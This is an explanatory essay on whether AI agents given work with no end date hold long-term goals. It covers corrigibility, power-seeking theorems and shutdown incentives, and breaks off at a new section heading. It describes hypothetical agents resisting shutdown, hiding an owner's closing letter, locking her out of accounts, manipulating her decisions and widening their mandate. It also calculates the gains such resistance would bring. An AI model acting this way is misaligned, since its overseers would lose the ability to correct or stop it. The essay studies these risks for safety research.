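# AI agents given work without an end date: does doing the job well amount to having a long-term goal?

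## Work without an end date and the distinction it puts in question

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by sending email, placing orders, running programs or moving money. Most of the work people give agents ends when a specific task is done, such as booking a flight or repairing a program. An *indefinite assignment* is work with no such end. A company may ask an agent to run a business, carry on a line of research or maintain its computer systems without naming an end date or a point at which the work is done. Whether doing such work well amounts to having a long-term goal is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. The answer matters because many of the field's worries are specifically about systems with long-term goals.

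Suppose the owner of a small shop gives an agent a bank account, a list of suppliers and the instruction to run the shop at a profit, but doesn't say when to stop. The agent sets prices, reorders stock, answers customers and hires someone for Saturdays. The owner is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that assigns the work and may change or end it. "Run this shop at a profit" is the *assigned objective*. The agent's *mandate* is this objective plus the powers, budget and limits that go with it. SFist (2026) reported that the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent a San Francisco shop on much the same terms.

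### Being good at a job and having its result as a goal

Suppose that on Monday the agent has a smaller job, fixing a bug that makes the shop's website charge some customers twice. The agent reads the code, tries a repair that fails, tries another, runs the tests and stops. It has shown *competence*, the ability to bring about the results a task calls for. The owner can infer very little from this about what the agent will try to achieve on Tuesday.

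An agent's *held goal* is what its behaviour in fact tends to bring about, including when instructions change or lapse. This is a claim about behaviour, so it requires no opinion on whether a language model has feelings or desires. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, uses "wants" in a similarly thin sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By that standard the agent did want the repair on Monday, since it kept trying after the first attempt failed. But that want may have ended with the task. A bounded task makes this easy to test, because we can wait until it is over and see what the agent does. The goal lapsed with the job if the agent leaves the code alone, but outlived it if the agent reopens the code at night and undoes other programmers' changes to protect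 its fix.

No amount of ordinary good performance will show whether an agent running a shop has the shop's profit as a goal of its own or is merely following a standing instruction. Either agent will reorder the milk, order Christmas stock in September and get the freezer mended. As long as the instruction stands and both agents are good at the job, the owner may see no difference in their behaviour. To tell them apart, she has to interfere. She can order the agent to close the shop, or hand the accounts to a rival agent, or let the instruction lapse, and see what happens.

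It is also unclear whether competence and goals are separate things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes an assumption common in discussions of AI, that a system has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" that would serve a new goal as ably as the old one. Carlsmith thinks real systems may be much messier. Much human skill consists of habits and tastes that work in one setting. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons out every deal, but the same rules would work badly in another market. Carlsmith also imagines two equally able people applying for work on a factory farm. One loves the tasks for their own sake, while the other is an animal advocate who wants to give the wages away. The advocate will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion will interfere with his work.

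If agents are like this, an agent running a shop may have acquired a habit of keeping the shelves full that is neither quite a skill nor quite a goal. If the owner told it to wind the shop down, it might agree and draft the closing notice, but keep ordering milk. The orders would suggest that the habit had persisted, but they wouldn't show that the agent secretly wants profit.

### Four properties of work that are easy to confuse

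The shop assignment is long and open-ended and has no end date, but it is not irrevocable. An assignment can have some of these four properties without the others, and arguments about agents go wrong when they treat evidence about one property as evidence about another.

A task is long when it takes many steps. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) measure a task's horizon by the number of decisions and actions between its start and completion. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a task that was long in this sense, which was to reproduce a published result about reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by rewarding it. The agent ran about forty experiments over ten days and then was done, because it had a definite result to reproduce. Chen and colleagues define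 a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion for having reached it, so completion is part of the definition. By that definition, running a shop at a profit is not a task and has no horizon to measure.

An *open-ended* task leaves the agent to decide what counts as the next useful step. Such a task can still have a set end, as in "Spend this afternoon improving the website." *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "work openness" for a different property, the extent to which the agent must discover the relevant files, rules and people as it works. An agent looking for the cause of a double charge may have to discover all of these and still have no choice about what to achieve.

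Work without an end date can consist of short, bounded tasks. Xu and colleagues give the example of an obligation to keep a computer service within its operating limits, which may need only a short run each week but stays open for a quarter. Without the quarterly limit, the same brief checks would continue indefinitely. The example shows the difference between how long an agent runs and how long it remains responsible. An agent could also run for ten days without pause on work that ends.

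Finally, work is irrevocable when the principal cannot cancel it. A space probe beyond radio contact might have orders to photograph one moon and switch itself off. Nobody can revoke those orders, even though the job is short and has a clear end. The shop, by contrast, has no end date, but its owner could close it tomorrow.

Revocability in this sense depends on the principal's control of the keys, the passwords and the bank account, and doesn't settle what the agent itself pursues. An agent has a *revocable objective* if it pursues that objective only while the principal's instruction stands, and an *unconditional objective* if it pursues it whether or not the principal still wants it to. The shop's agent could have an unconditional objective even if the owner held every key. She could still stop the agent by locking it out, but withdrawing her instruction would not be enough.

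### How work stops

Work can stop when the task is complete, when a deadline arrives, when a budget is spent, or when the principal withdraws it. It can also continue indefinitely if nothing stops it.

Automated research offers clear examples because the people running it have to write down the stopping rule. In a common arrangement, the agent changes a program, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the score improved, and tries again. There is always another change to try. *EnvOpt* (2026) instructs the agent to continue until it runs out of ideas or reaches its spending budget, and then to complete the task by writing a report. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) uses a preset number of rounds, though a person may interrupt sooner. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the researchers told the agent to run until someone stopped it, and a program prompted it to continue whenever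 it stopped on its own. They typically stopped it after 50 to 200 rounds.

These rules differ in who applies them. An agent told to work "until you run out of ideas" decides for itself when to stop, and may give up early or never. In *Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* (2026), the agent continues until a separate script returns the word STOP, so it does not have to track complicated halting conditions itself.

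The distinction applies differently to the shop, a research programme and a data centre (a building full of servers, where an agent might manage the cooling and workload).

| What could stop the work | Shop | Research programme | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | None | An answer, if the question is narrow enough | None |
| Deadline | Only if the owner sets one | The end of a grant | The end of a service contract |
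| Spent budget | Only if the shop loses money | The usual stop | Unlikely while customers pay |
| Withdrawal | The owner closes or sells | The funder loses interest | The operator replaces the agent |
| Nothing | Possible if the shop pays its way | Possible only with endless funds | Possible if nobody dares switch it off |

The limit in the budget row is less reliable for the shop agent. Experiments cost money and seldom earn any, so a research agent with a fixed sum will eventually run out of money, however good it is. A shop agent that does well refills its own account, so the budget stops only a failing agent. An owner who relied on the budget as a safeguard would lose it just as the agent became good at the job.

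At the data centre, the difficulty is in withdrawing the agent. The operator can dismiss it, but the servers will still need cooling that night, so someone or something must take over at once. In the shop, locking the door ends both the agent's assignment and the work, but at the data centre the work continues after the assignment ends. Because a clumsy handover could do damage, the operator has a reason to put off dismissing the agent.

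Xu and colleagues hold that the description of an ongoing responsibility should specify the conditions to maintain, the agreed interval, and the criteria for closing or renewing it. The shop owner's instruction includes only one of these three.

### What keeps an agent running for weeks

A language model does nothing between requests, and each request starts only from the text that comes with it. An agent can keep working because the software around the model, the *harness*, carries out the actions the model proposes, returns the results and calls the model again. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, the agent keeps notes in files and reads them at the start of each session. A timer or an outside event starts the next session. In the ten-day reproduction by Nijkamp and colleagues, a clock woke a fresh session, which read the files, applied rules fixed in advance, acted, saved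 its state and set the time of the next wake. The campaign took 211 wakes and 47 resets of the working text, with a person attending once a day. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) ends its turn after submitting an experiment and resumes when the experiment finishes, using its log as memory. No single run of the model lasts for weeks, but the notes do, and so do the dispositions that training has left in the model, which every session shares. A goal that persisted from month to month could be in either the notes or the dispositions. A shopkeeper who owns the agent can read and rewrite the notes but has no easy way to inspect the dispositions.

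### Instrumental goals and the length of a goal

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. The shop agent looks after its credit with suppliers because credit helps it stock the shop. Some things, such as money, access and staying in operation, help with almost any goal. An agent cannot earn the shop a profit after the owner has replaced it, so an agent that cares about the profit has some reason to avoid replacement, even if nobody mentioned survival to it. That reason may be weak, and other things the agent cares about may outweigh it.

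The strength of an agent's incentive to seek power depends partly on how far ahead its goal reaches. Carlsmith considers systems that care only about reward within an *episode*, the stretch of training over which reward is added up. Suppose no AI system could seize power from its developers in less than six months. A system whose concern ends sooner gains nothing by helping to prepare the attempt, and might even gain by informing on other systems that were preparing one, if that brought it reward. Carlsmith also compares the goal of making between three and five paperclips before five o'clock today with the goal of making as many as possible across all of time. An agent can almost fully achieve the first without taking anything from anyone, but the second gives it a use for every additional resource.

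In the shop example, an agent that cares only about takings up to Saturday has little use for a hidden copy of the bank password on Friday evening. If the agent instead cares about profit with no time limit, it has as much to gain from the password on any Friday as on the first, because it never has less time left to use it. It also has a reason, which the first agent lacks, to make preparations that take a long time to become useful, such as making itself hard to replace.

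A short-term goal is not necessarily safe. Carlsmith allows that a sufficiently powerful system told to solve one mathematical problem might commandeer a great deal of computing power to check its answer repeatedly. Short-term goals also offer less reassurance as the episode gets longer. And some goals only look short-term. Carlsmith describes a system that wants a number in a database never to be edited. The number may record one day's work, but the system would have to guard it forever. Similarly, the goal "make December's profit as large as possible" ends on the 31st, but "make sure the books always show a large profit for December" requires protecting the books indefinitely.

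All of this concerns the goal the agent holds, so an endless assignment raises the same danger only if that goal is endless too. There are three views on whether it is.

### Three views and what divides them

One view, which Soares's post supports, is that being good at an endless job is having a long-term goal. On this view, keeping a shop profitable through every surprise consists in steering towards profit past every obstacle, and an owner who wants to close the shop may be another obstacle. A second view is that the assigned objective stays conditional on whoever assigned it, so a good agent works for the shop's profit as a good manager does, only for as long as the owner wants it. A third view is that nobody needs to hand over an endless objective, because the work can be divided into *renewable mandates*, each of which lapses on a set date unless the principal renews it. Someone could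 hold both the first and third views, and divide the work into terms because she feared what an agent good at the endless version would be like.

Much of the disagreement depends on what agents do when the owner withdraws the assignment. The conditional view is stronger if they stop and hand over control, even as they get better at the work, and weaker if skilled agents find ways around the order. The source of the objective may also matter. An agent that reads "run this shop at a profit" in its notes each morning might drop the aim when someone deletes the line, but training on long stretches of profitable shopkeeping might make the aim the agent's own. Even an agent that would obey any order to stop may drift into *mandate widening* while the instruction stands, taking on work the principal did not assign as if it were part of the job, such as opening a second shop. Renewal dates would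 help with that only if the owner noticed the second shop when she came to renew. She would also have to be willing to keep setting the dates, and competition may make her reluctant if a rival shop's agent never has to stop and ask.

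## The view that doing an endless job well is having a long-term goal

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argued that an AI that succeeded at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, without coming to want things would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that anyone who had expected goal-driven AI should reconsider. He replied that the models of 2023 were also poor at long projects, and that these two shortcomings were "more-or-less the same fact".

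### Why long work needs a steady target

Long projects go wrong in ways nobody foresees. In one month the shop's pipes might burst, its bakery might go bankrupt and its Saturday assistant might quit. An agent that changed its aim after each setback would make a profit only by luck. To make one reliably, it must keep pursuing profit whatever happens, and an agent that does this wants profit in Soares's thin sense of the word. He treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves already steers towards checkmate, and the more an agent's success depends on revising long plans, the more consistently it will push the world towards particular outcomes.

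One alternative is to write the whole plan in advance, so that the agent only has to follow it. Soares rejected this idea in a comment that a participant later quoted in the discussion beneath *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, then more branches for every result of the next experiment, and it would soon be too large to write. The planner would also have to work out in advance what theory each possible result would suggest. Even chess is too complicated for such a plan. The job needs a reasoner that looks at what has actually happened and decides what to do next. In the shop, on the morning after the pipes burst, something has to work out how the business can still make money.

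Soares calls a system with this skill a wrench-remover, because it deals with whatever wrenches the world throws into its plans. He expects the skill to extend to people who get in the way, and writes that someone trying to shut the system down would be "just another wrench".

He also claims, though he says he argues for this less, that the target need not be the one the system's makers intended. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to spread their genes, but the invention of birth control showed that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Similarly, an agent that had kept a shop profitable for a year might turn out to have been pursuing high sales. The owner would learn this only when higher sales stopped bringing higher profit, perhaps when the agent began selling below cost.

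A reviewer, writing later beneath Soares's post, calls the post's main point old but important. The reviewer says that an investor who complains that AI still cannot found and run a company has noticed the same thing as a safety researcher who is relieved that AI does not pursue long-range goals on its own. If so, any progress towards the agent the investor wants is also progress towards the one the researcher fears.

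### Whether a new instruction would change the target

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the Alignment Forum discussion that wanting in this limited sense is not alarming. A language model asked how to raise a shop's profits will suggest ways around each obstacle, but it may apply the same skill to closing the shop if asked to do that instead. If a new prompt changes what the system wants, its user controls what it wants, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on people lacking that control. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it shifted between two meanings of "want". Another commenter compared some agents to a short-sighted employee whose work still serves a long-range plan because a manager who thinks further ahead keeps redirecting the employee.

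A defender of the post replied that a want is still a want even if people can see and change it. The defender treats the connection between long-range ability and wanting as the first issue, and whether people can control the wants as a separate one.

This is a fair defence of the post's title, but it doesn't support the conclusion about shutdown. The behavioural argument gives good reason to think that a competent shop agent steers towards profit while the instruction to do so stands. The owner becomes "just another wrench" only if the agent keeps steering towards profit after she asks for something else. Even then, it might want other things more. The reviewer points out that an agent could want a distant result and also want to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first whenever the two conflicted.

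### A result that never arrives

The long projects in Soares's post, an engineering project to build a machine and a series of novels, come to an end. Applying the argument to assignments with no end date requires a further step.

However persistently a chess program steers towards checkmate, it has nothing left to steer towards once the game is won. An agent running a shop for profit never reaches that point, because there is always another day on which the shop could make money. If being good at a job means steering towards its result, then being good at a job whose result has no end means steering towards something with no end. On this view, nobody has to add a long-term goal to the shop agent, because the owner asked for one when she asked for a reliable shopkeeper without setting an end date.

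With such a goal, the shop agent also stands to lose all future profit whenever the owner dismisses it. By contrast, a chess program unplugged one move before checkmate loses only one move's worth of progress, and after checkmate it loses nothing. The size of the shop agent's loss depends on how heavily it weighs the distant future.

### What staying in charge is worth

*Continuation value* is how much an agent's objective gains if the agent stays in charge from now on. Suppose the shop earns 100 a day with the agent and nothing without it. Suppose also that the agent values money tomorrow at a fraction g of money today, money the day after at g × g, and so on. The fraction g is the agent's *discount factor*, and a patient agent has a g close to 1. The continuation value is

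100 + 100g + 100g² + … = 100/(1 − g).

At g = 0.99 this comes to 10,000, and at g = 0.999 to 100,000. The less patient agent gives half weight to money about ten weeks away, and the more patient one to money nearly two years away. An agent with ten days left has at most 1,000 at stake, however patient it is.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the owner replaces the agent. Each future day's earnings count only if the agent is still there, so g becomes 0.99 × g in the formula. At g = 0.999, the continuation value drops from 100,000 to about 9,100. An agent with an unconditional objective would therefore gain about 90,900 by removing the chance of replacement.

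| Agent | Value if nobody can replace it | Value with a 1% daily chance of replacement | Gain from removing the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days left, g = 0.999 | 996 | 952 | 44 |
| No end date, g = 0.99 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 4,975 |
| No end date, g = 0.999 | 100,000 | 9,100 | 90,900 |

These gains affect which gambles are worthwhile. Suppose the agent could try to lock the owner out of the accounts, and would be dismissed instantly if it failed. The agent with ten days left would gain on average by trying only if the chance of failure were below about 4%. For the patient agent with no end date, the threshold would be about 91%. A safeguard that worked nine times out of ten would easily deter the ten-day agent but not quite deter the patient one.

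If the owner responded by asking for a less patient agent, they would get a worse shopkeeper. In mid-September, an agent with g = 0.99 values Christmas takings at about 37% of their face value, so it would turn down stock that was certain to double the money spent on it by Christmas. An agent with g = 0.999 would buy the stock. The same patience also raises the value of staying in charge, so the owner can't use g to reduce that value without making the agent worse at seasonal ordering.

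Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a general version of this trade-off. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some conditions that look innocuous will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more.

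The agent might want to *cause* the pressing if it expected to do better afterwards, and something similar can happen in the shop. The example has so far assumed that the shop earns nothing after the agent is removed. Suppose instead that a replacement would earn 90 a day, and that the agent cares about the shop's profit whoever earns it. Then the patient agent gains only about 9,090 by removing the chance of replacement, a tenth of the earlier figure. If the replacement would be just as good, the agent gains nothing, and if the replacement would be better, it should welcome the change. The incentive to avoid removal is therefore largest when the agent is much better than any alternative, when the owner means to close the shop, or when the agent wants to be the one running it.

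### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The calculation above assumes the agent's goal is known. If Soares is right that the goal may differ from the one the owner assigned, the owner doesn't know what the agent is adding up. The power-seeking theorems are an attempt to reason about agents whose goals are unknown, by working out what the best course of action would be under most of the goals an agent might have.

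Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a standard model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most discounted reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

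Here V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The formula averages over the possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into a rate per step. A state has high power if an agent starting there could collect a lot of reward under many different reward functions.

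Suppose the shop can close for good, or stay open and settle into selling either coffee or flowers, and each of these three outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the shop closes, the reward averages 1/2. If it stays open, whoever runs it can pick the better of coffee and flowers, and the better of two random draws averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues obtain the same figures in an abstract example, where 1/2 is the power of shutdown and 2/3 is the power of a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places.

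They then prove that under suitable conditions most reward functions favour keeping options open. The proof takes any reward function that makes closing best and swaps the rewards for closing and selling coffee, which makes staying open best. Each function that favours closing can be paired in this way with a different one that favours staying open, so closing cannot be best under a majority of functions. For example, three different rewards can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and closing is best in only two.

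When the discount factor g is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so later options are worth nothing to it, and with random rewards it is equally likely to choose either of two next states. For any g between 0 and 1, the paper proves that agents tend to keep their options open, but only in environments that meet symmetry conditions, which it acknowledges are hard to satisfy. Its more widely applicable result about shutdown is for g = 1. The sum 100/(1 − g) would then be infinite, so the agent compares long-run average rewards instead, and no temporary loss counts against a permanent gain. Under most reward functions, such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state that repeats forever, so it tends to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a state of that kind. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards to what happens in the game favour staying alive.

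The result about shutdown thus concerns an agent with the sort of horizon an endless assignment seems to call for. But the theorems count reward functions and don't measure how much the agent would gain. A reward function that favours staying open by a tiny amount counts as much as one that favours it by 90,900. To argue that patience strengthens the incentive, a supporter of this view has to rely on the continuation value and on Thornley's theorems.

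Turner and colleagues note that their theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and often can't see everything relevant to their task. In some cases, most reward functions also favour actions other than those that seek power in the formal sense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

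### Taking resources before a deadline

An older model, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), includes resources directly and doesn't require an endless horizon. Its universe consists of separate regions, and an agent spends resources to act in each. Some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent must halt everywhere after a finite number of steps, and only the final state of the universe counts.

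The paper calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and yields something extra. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve something better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

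The paper's example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible and values them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit for energy or spend energy to flip one. With enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it flips or burns the 0s until at most one is left. It leaves neither region alone, which the paper presents as a warning to anyone living there.

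The model suggests that an end date gives less protection than the ten-day row of the table implies. An agent whose only goal is to have as much money as possible in the shop's account on 31 December has no reason to resist dismissal on 1 January, but it has a strong reason to sell the shop's shelves on 30 December. An agent that cared about profit forever would keep the shelves because it would need them in the new year. An endless goal gives an agent more reason to stay in charge, but also more reason to look after the business.

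### Thorstad's objection

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems fall well short of the conclusion people draw from them. He separates three claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

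He is especially critical of arguments that count reward functions. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these actions make helping her a bad choice, but this isn't evidence that a moderately decent person will harm her. Designers of AI systems likewise don't choose goals at random. In the universe of bits, they could give a high weight to the region with people in it, and the agent would then bring in resources from elsewhere.

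Thorstad also raises a problem he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. Suppose the shop agent can enter a Dreamland with 100 such states or settle into selling coffee or flowers. If the best reward is equally likely to be in any of the 102 states, entering Dreamland is best 98% of the time. Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two responses. They can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize Dreamland as a form of shutdown, but then counting states is a poor guide to how agents value shutdown. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. In that case, giving agents a Dreamland is an easy way to make them harmless.

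A supporter of this view can reply without counting reward functions, because the goal is already known when an agent holds the shop's profit as an unconditional objective. Counting sheep in Dreamland earns the shop nothing, so this agent would refuse to retire there however many states Dreamland had. Its designers chose this goal because shop owners will pay for an agent that makes a profit. Thornley's theorems also support the reply, because their conditions concern the agent's own properties, and they connect its patience to how much it will sacrifice.

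The reply supports only a much weaker conclusion. A gain of 90,900 gives an agent a reason to hide an email from the owner or to make the accounts hard for anyone else to follow. That is far from a reason to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's criticism still holds on that point.

His example of the bank also applies to the shop, because the agent may have scruples. If the agent treats deceiving the owner as a loss of 5,000, that is just enough to stop it at g = 0.99, where it would gain 4,975, but far too small at g = 0.999. A flat refusal to deceive the owner, whatever the gain, would work at any level of patience. Thorstad mentions constraints of this kind, along with limits on how much an agent can value any outcome, among the familiar ways to block bad trade-offs.

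### What the argument assumes

The figure of 90,900 depends on the agent holding its objective unconditionally. If the agent values the shop's profit only on days when the owner wants it to run the shop, it places no value on the profit it would miss after a dismissal, so it gains nothing by preventing the dismissal. An agent with either kind of objective would work around the same burst pipes and bankrupt bakeries, so we cannot use the behavioural argument to tell which kind it has.

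The calculation also assumes that a single agent has the objective throughout, since it adds up 100 a day for years. But a language-model agent works in sessions. If each session's objective covers only its own day's takings, a chain of sessions could run the shop for decades without any of them having more than 100 at stake.

A supporter might answer that the model, its notes and the software around it steer the shop towards profit year after year, so the system as a whole has the long-term goal even if no session does. That may reasonably describe the system's behaviour. But the 90,900 can affect what the system does only if some session gives up something today for profit that later sessions will earn. A session would do that if it cared about the shop's profit no matter who earned it. It would not object to handing over to an equally good replacement, but it would still have a reason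 to resist an owner who wanted to close the shop.

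## The view that an assigned objective stays conditional on the principal

An owner could tell her agent to "run the shop for as long as I want it run" or to "make the shop profitable for ever". The daily work would be the same under both instructions until she changed her plans. Suppose she writes a letter on 1 November saying that the shop will close at the end of the month. An agent running the shop for as long as she wants would stop ordering for December, but an agent committed to permanent profit would have a reason to make sure the letter was never delivered.

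An agent that takes the first wording literally has a revocable objective, while "for ever" describes an unconditional one. People who hold the conditional view think that a competent agent can have a revocable objective, and that developers should aim for this. They can accept that such an agent works around problems like burst pipes and bankrupt bakeries, but they deny that it must treat the owner as another obstacle.

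An agent with a revocable objective can still plan far ahead. A human manager whose employer could dismiss her with a month's notice may sign a five-year lease, because the employer probably wants the shop to be there in five years. Her plan covers five years, but she has reason to carry it out only while her employer wants the shop open. So an agent's preparations for next Christmas don't show that it would still want the Christmas takings if the owner decided to close the shop.

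Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the same structure in his dog, which picks up disgusting things on walks and drops them when asked. He explains this by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once its owner has asked it to drop the thing, it would rather let go. Someone who had only seen the dog eat would have wrongly predicted that it would refuse.

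Safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who are trying to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. The agent should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It shouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it should preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents. Having a revocable objective covers only part of this. An agent running a shop might have an objective that would end when it read a letter from the owner telling it to stop, but still persuade her not to write one, or leave the letterbox jammed.

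### Who holds the view

Paul Christiano, who objected to Soares's argument on the Alignment Forum, had earlier proposed "approval-directed" agents. At each step, such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly if she thought about it at length. A shop agent of this kind has no profit target to protect. It orders milk and prepares for Christmas because the owner would approve of both. Any long-range plan in its behaviour comes from her judgement about which steps are sensible. Once she has decided to close the shop, she would rate another milk order poorly, so the agent doesn't place one.

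The rating reflects how the owner would judge the action itself on reflection, not how pleased she is afterwards. This is meant to rule out flattery. A misleading report might please her, but she wouldn't approve of the agent sending it if she understood what it was doing. The weakness is that the agent has to predict what she would think of steps she may not be able to follow, and a shop agent with ten years' experience may take many of those.

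Christiano later described corrigibility more broadly, as helping the overseer stay informed, remain in control and fix any mistakes she made in building the agent. He thought an agent that cared about what its overseer wanted would be corrigible in this sense if she wanted it to be. He also expected a roughly corrigible agent to help people make it more corrigible, so developers could start with an imperfect one.

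John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) give another version of the view in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a baker who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake, and so doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the baker first has to go and buy cocoa, a melted oven or broken eggs would matter, because the cocoa is useful only if the rest of the baking can go ahead. The errand therefore comes with unstated limits on how much damage the baker can do along the way.

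They then imagine the baker as a restaurant chef whose only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients that any dish might need. It also makes sense to put the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Because money and clean counters are useful for almost any dish, the chef has a reason to keep them available to everyone instead of grabbing them. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior looks a lot like corrigibility and takes no special design.

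The example fits an owner who wants to change how the restaurant runs better than one who wants to close it. A chef devoted to the restaurant's long-term success would share the eggs but would have good reason to fight the closing notice. Wentworth and Lorell concede something close to this when they say that the chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city, since the chef is considerate only towards people working towards the same end. An owner who no longer wants a restaurant is in a similar position to the taxi driver. If the chef wanted the restaurant to succeed only because the owner needed an income, the notice would remove the chef's reason to cook.

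Wentworth and Lorell suggest going further and building a mind with no terminal goals at all. It would avoid interfering with things that are useful for most purposes, whoever was pursuing them. Being able to close your own shop is useful for many purposes, so such a mind might well not interfere with that. But they offer this as a research programme, and they list working out what an instrumental goal is, with all its unstated limits, as work still to be done.

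AI companies have put versions of the conditional view into the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), under the heading "No other objectives", permits a model to pursue only goals that follow from the applicable instructions. The model may not adopt extra goals such as preserving itself, evading shutdown or accumulating money, computing power or passwords. It may consider these only as a means to following instructions. Neither the businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor their users can override the rule.

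OpenAI also ranks instructions by who gives them. Its own rules come first, then those of the business that sets up an agent, then requests from the agent's users. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank if the two conflict. The shop agent should therefore ignore a customer who tells it to close the shop, but obey the owner's letter of 1 November, which replaces her instruction to run it. Until then, the agent could keep a backup of its notes to do its job. Afterwards, it has no instruction that its own survival could help it carry out. The replacement rule doesn't cover an owner who stops writing, although OpenAI separately requires a time limit on what an agent may do unsupervised.

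In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI applies the same restriction to its own mission. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It also describes the Model Spec as a target that its released models do not yet fully meet. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. For example, a shop agent might have learned to stop when told to in training exercises, but not when a real owner closes a profitable shop.

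Anthropic, by contrast, wants its Claude models to have good values of their own, not only goals that come from instructions. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 also sets a very high priority, for now, on not undermining legitimate human oversight, even where Claude's own ethical judgement points the other way. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work, or resist being shut down or retrained. A shop agent following the constitution might care about the Saturday assistant's job and say so when the owner announced the closure, but it would still hand over the keys. The OpenAI agent is supposed to have no goal that could conflict with closing, whereas the Anthropic agent may have one but is supposed to rank it below human oversight.

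### Changing the owner's mind instead of disobeying her

An agent that runs the shop "for as long as I want it run" may still have an incentive to influence what the owner wants. Suppose its objective is the total profit from every day on which she wants the shop open. Once she has decided to close, it gains nothing by locking her out. But while she is still deciding, every extra day she wants the shop open adds another 100 to the total. If the agent could stop her from ever deciding to close, it would gain as much as an agent with an unconditional objective would gain by stopping her from carrying out the decision.

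Such an agent would never disobey an order, but it would try to influence which orders it received. It might put the best month at the top of the accounts, or mention the estate agent's call a week late. Honest advice is harmless here, since an owner who is thinking of closing wants to know if trade is about to pick up. But the agent has the same reason to say that trade is about to pick up when it isn't.

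Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies this problem in agents that learn their values from people. An agent's existing values can make it less willing to learn new ones and lead it to manipulate how people teach it. Armstrong fully solves the problem for agents that assign probabilities to possible sets of values, but notes that nobody yet knows how to build general agents of that type.

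Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has nothing to gain from influencing the decision than one that is penalised for manipulation. They think a penalty is the wrong approach, because the agent would look for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition of manipulation had missed. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Three formal designs try to remove the incentive in different ways.

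### Compensating the agent for closing

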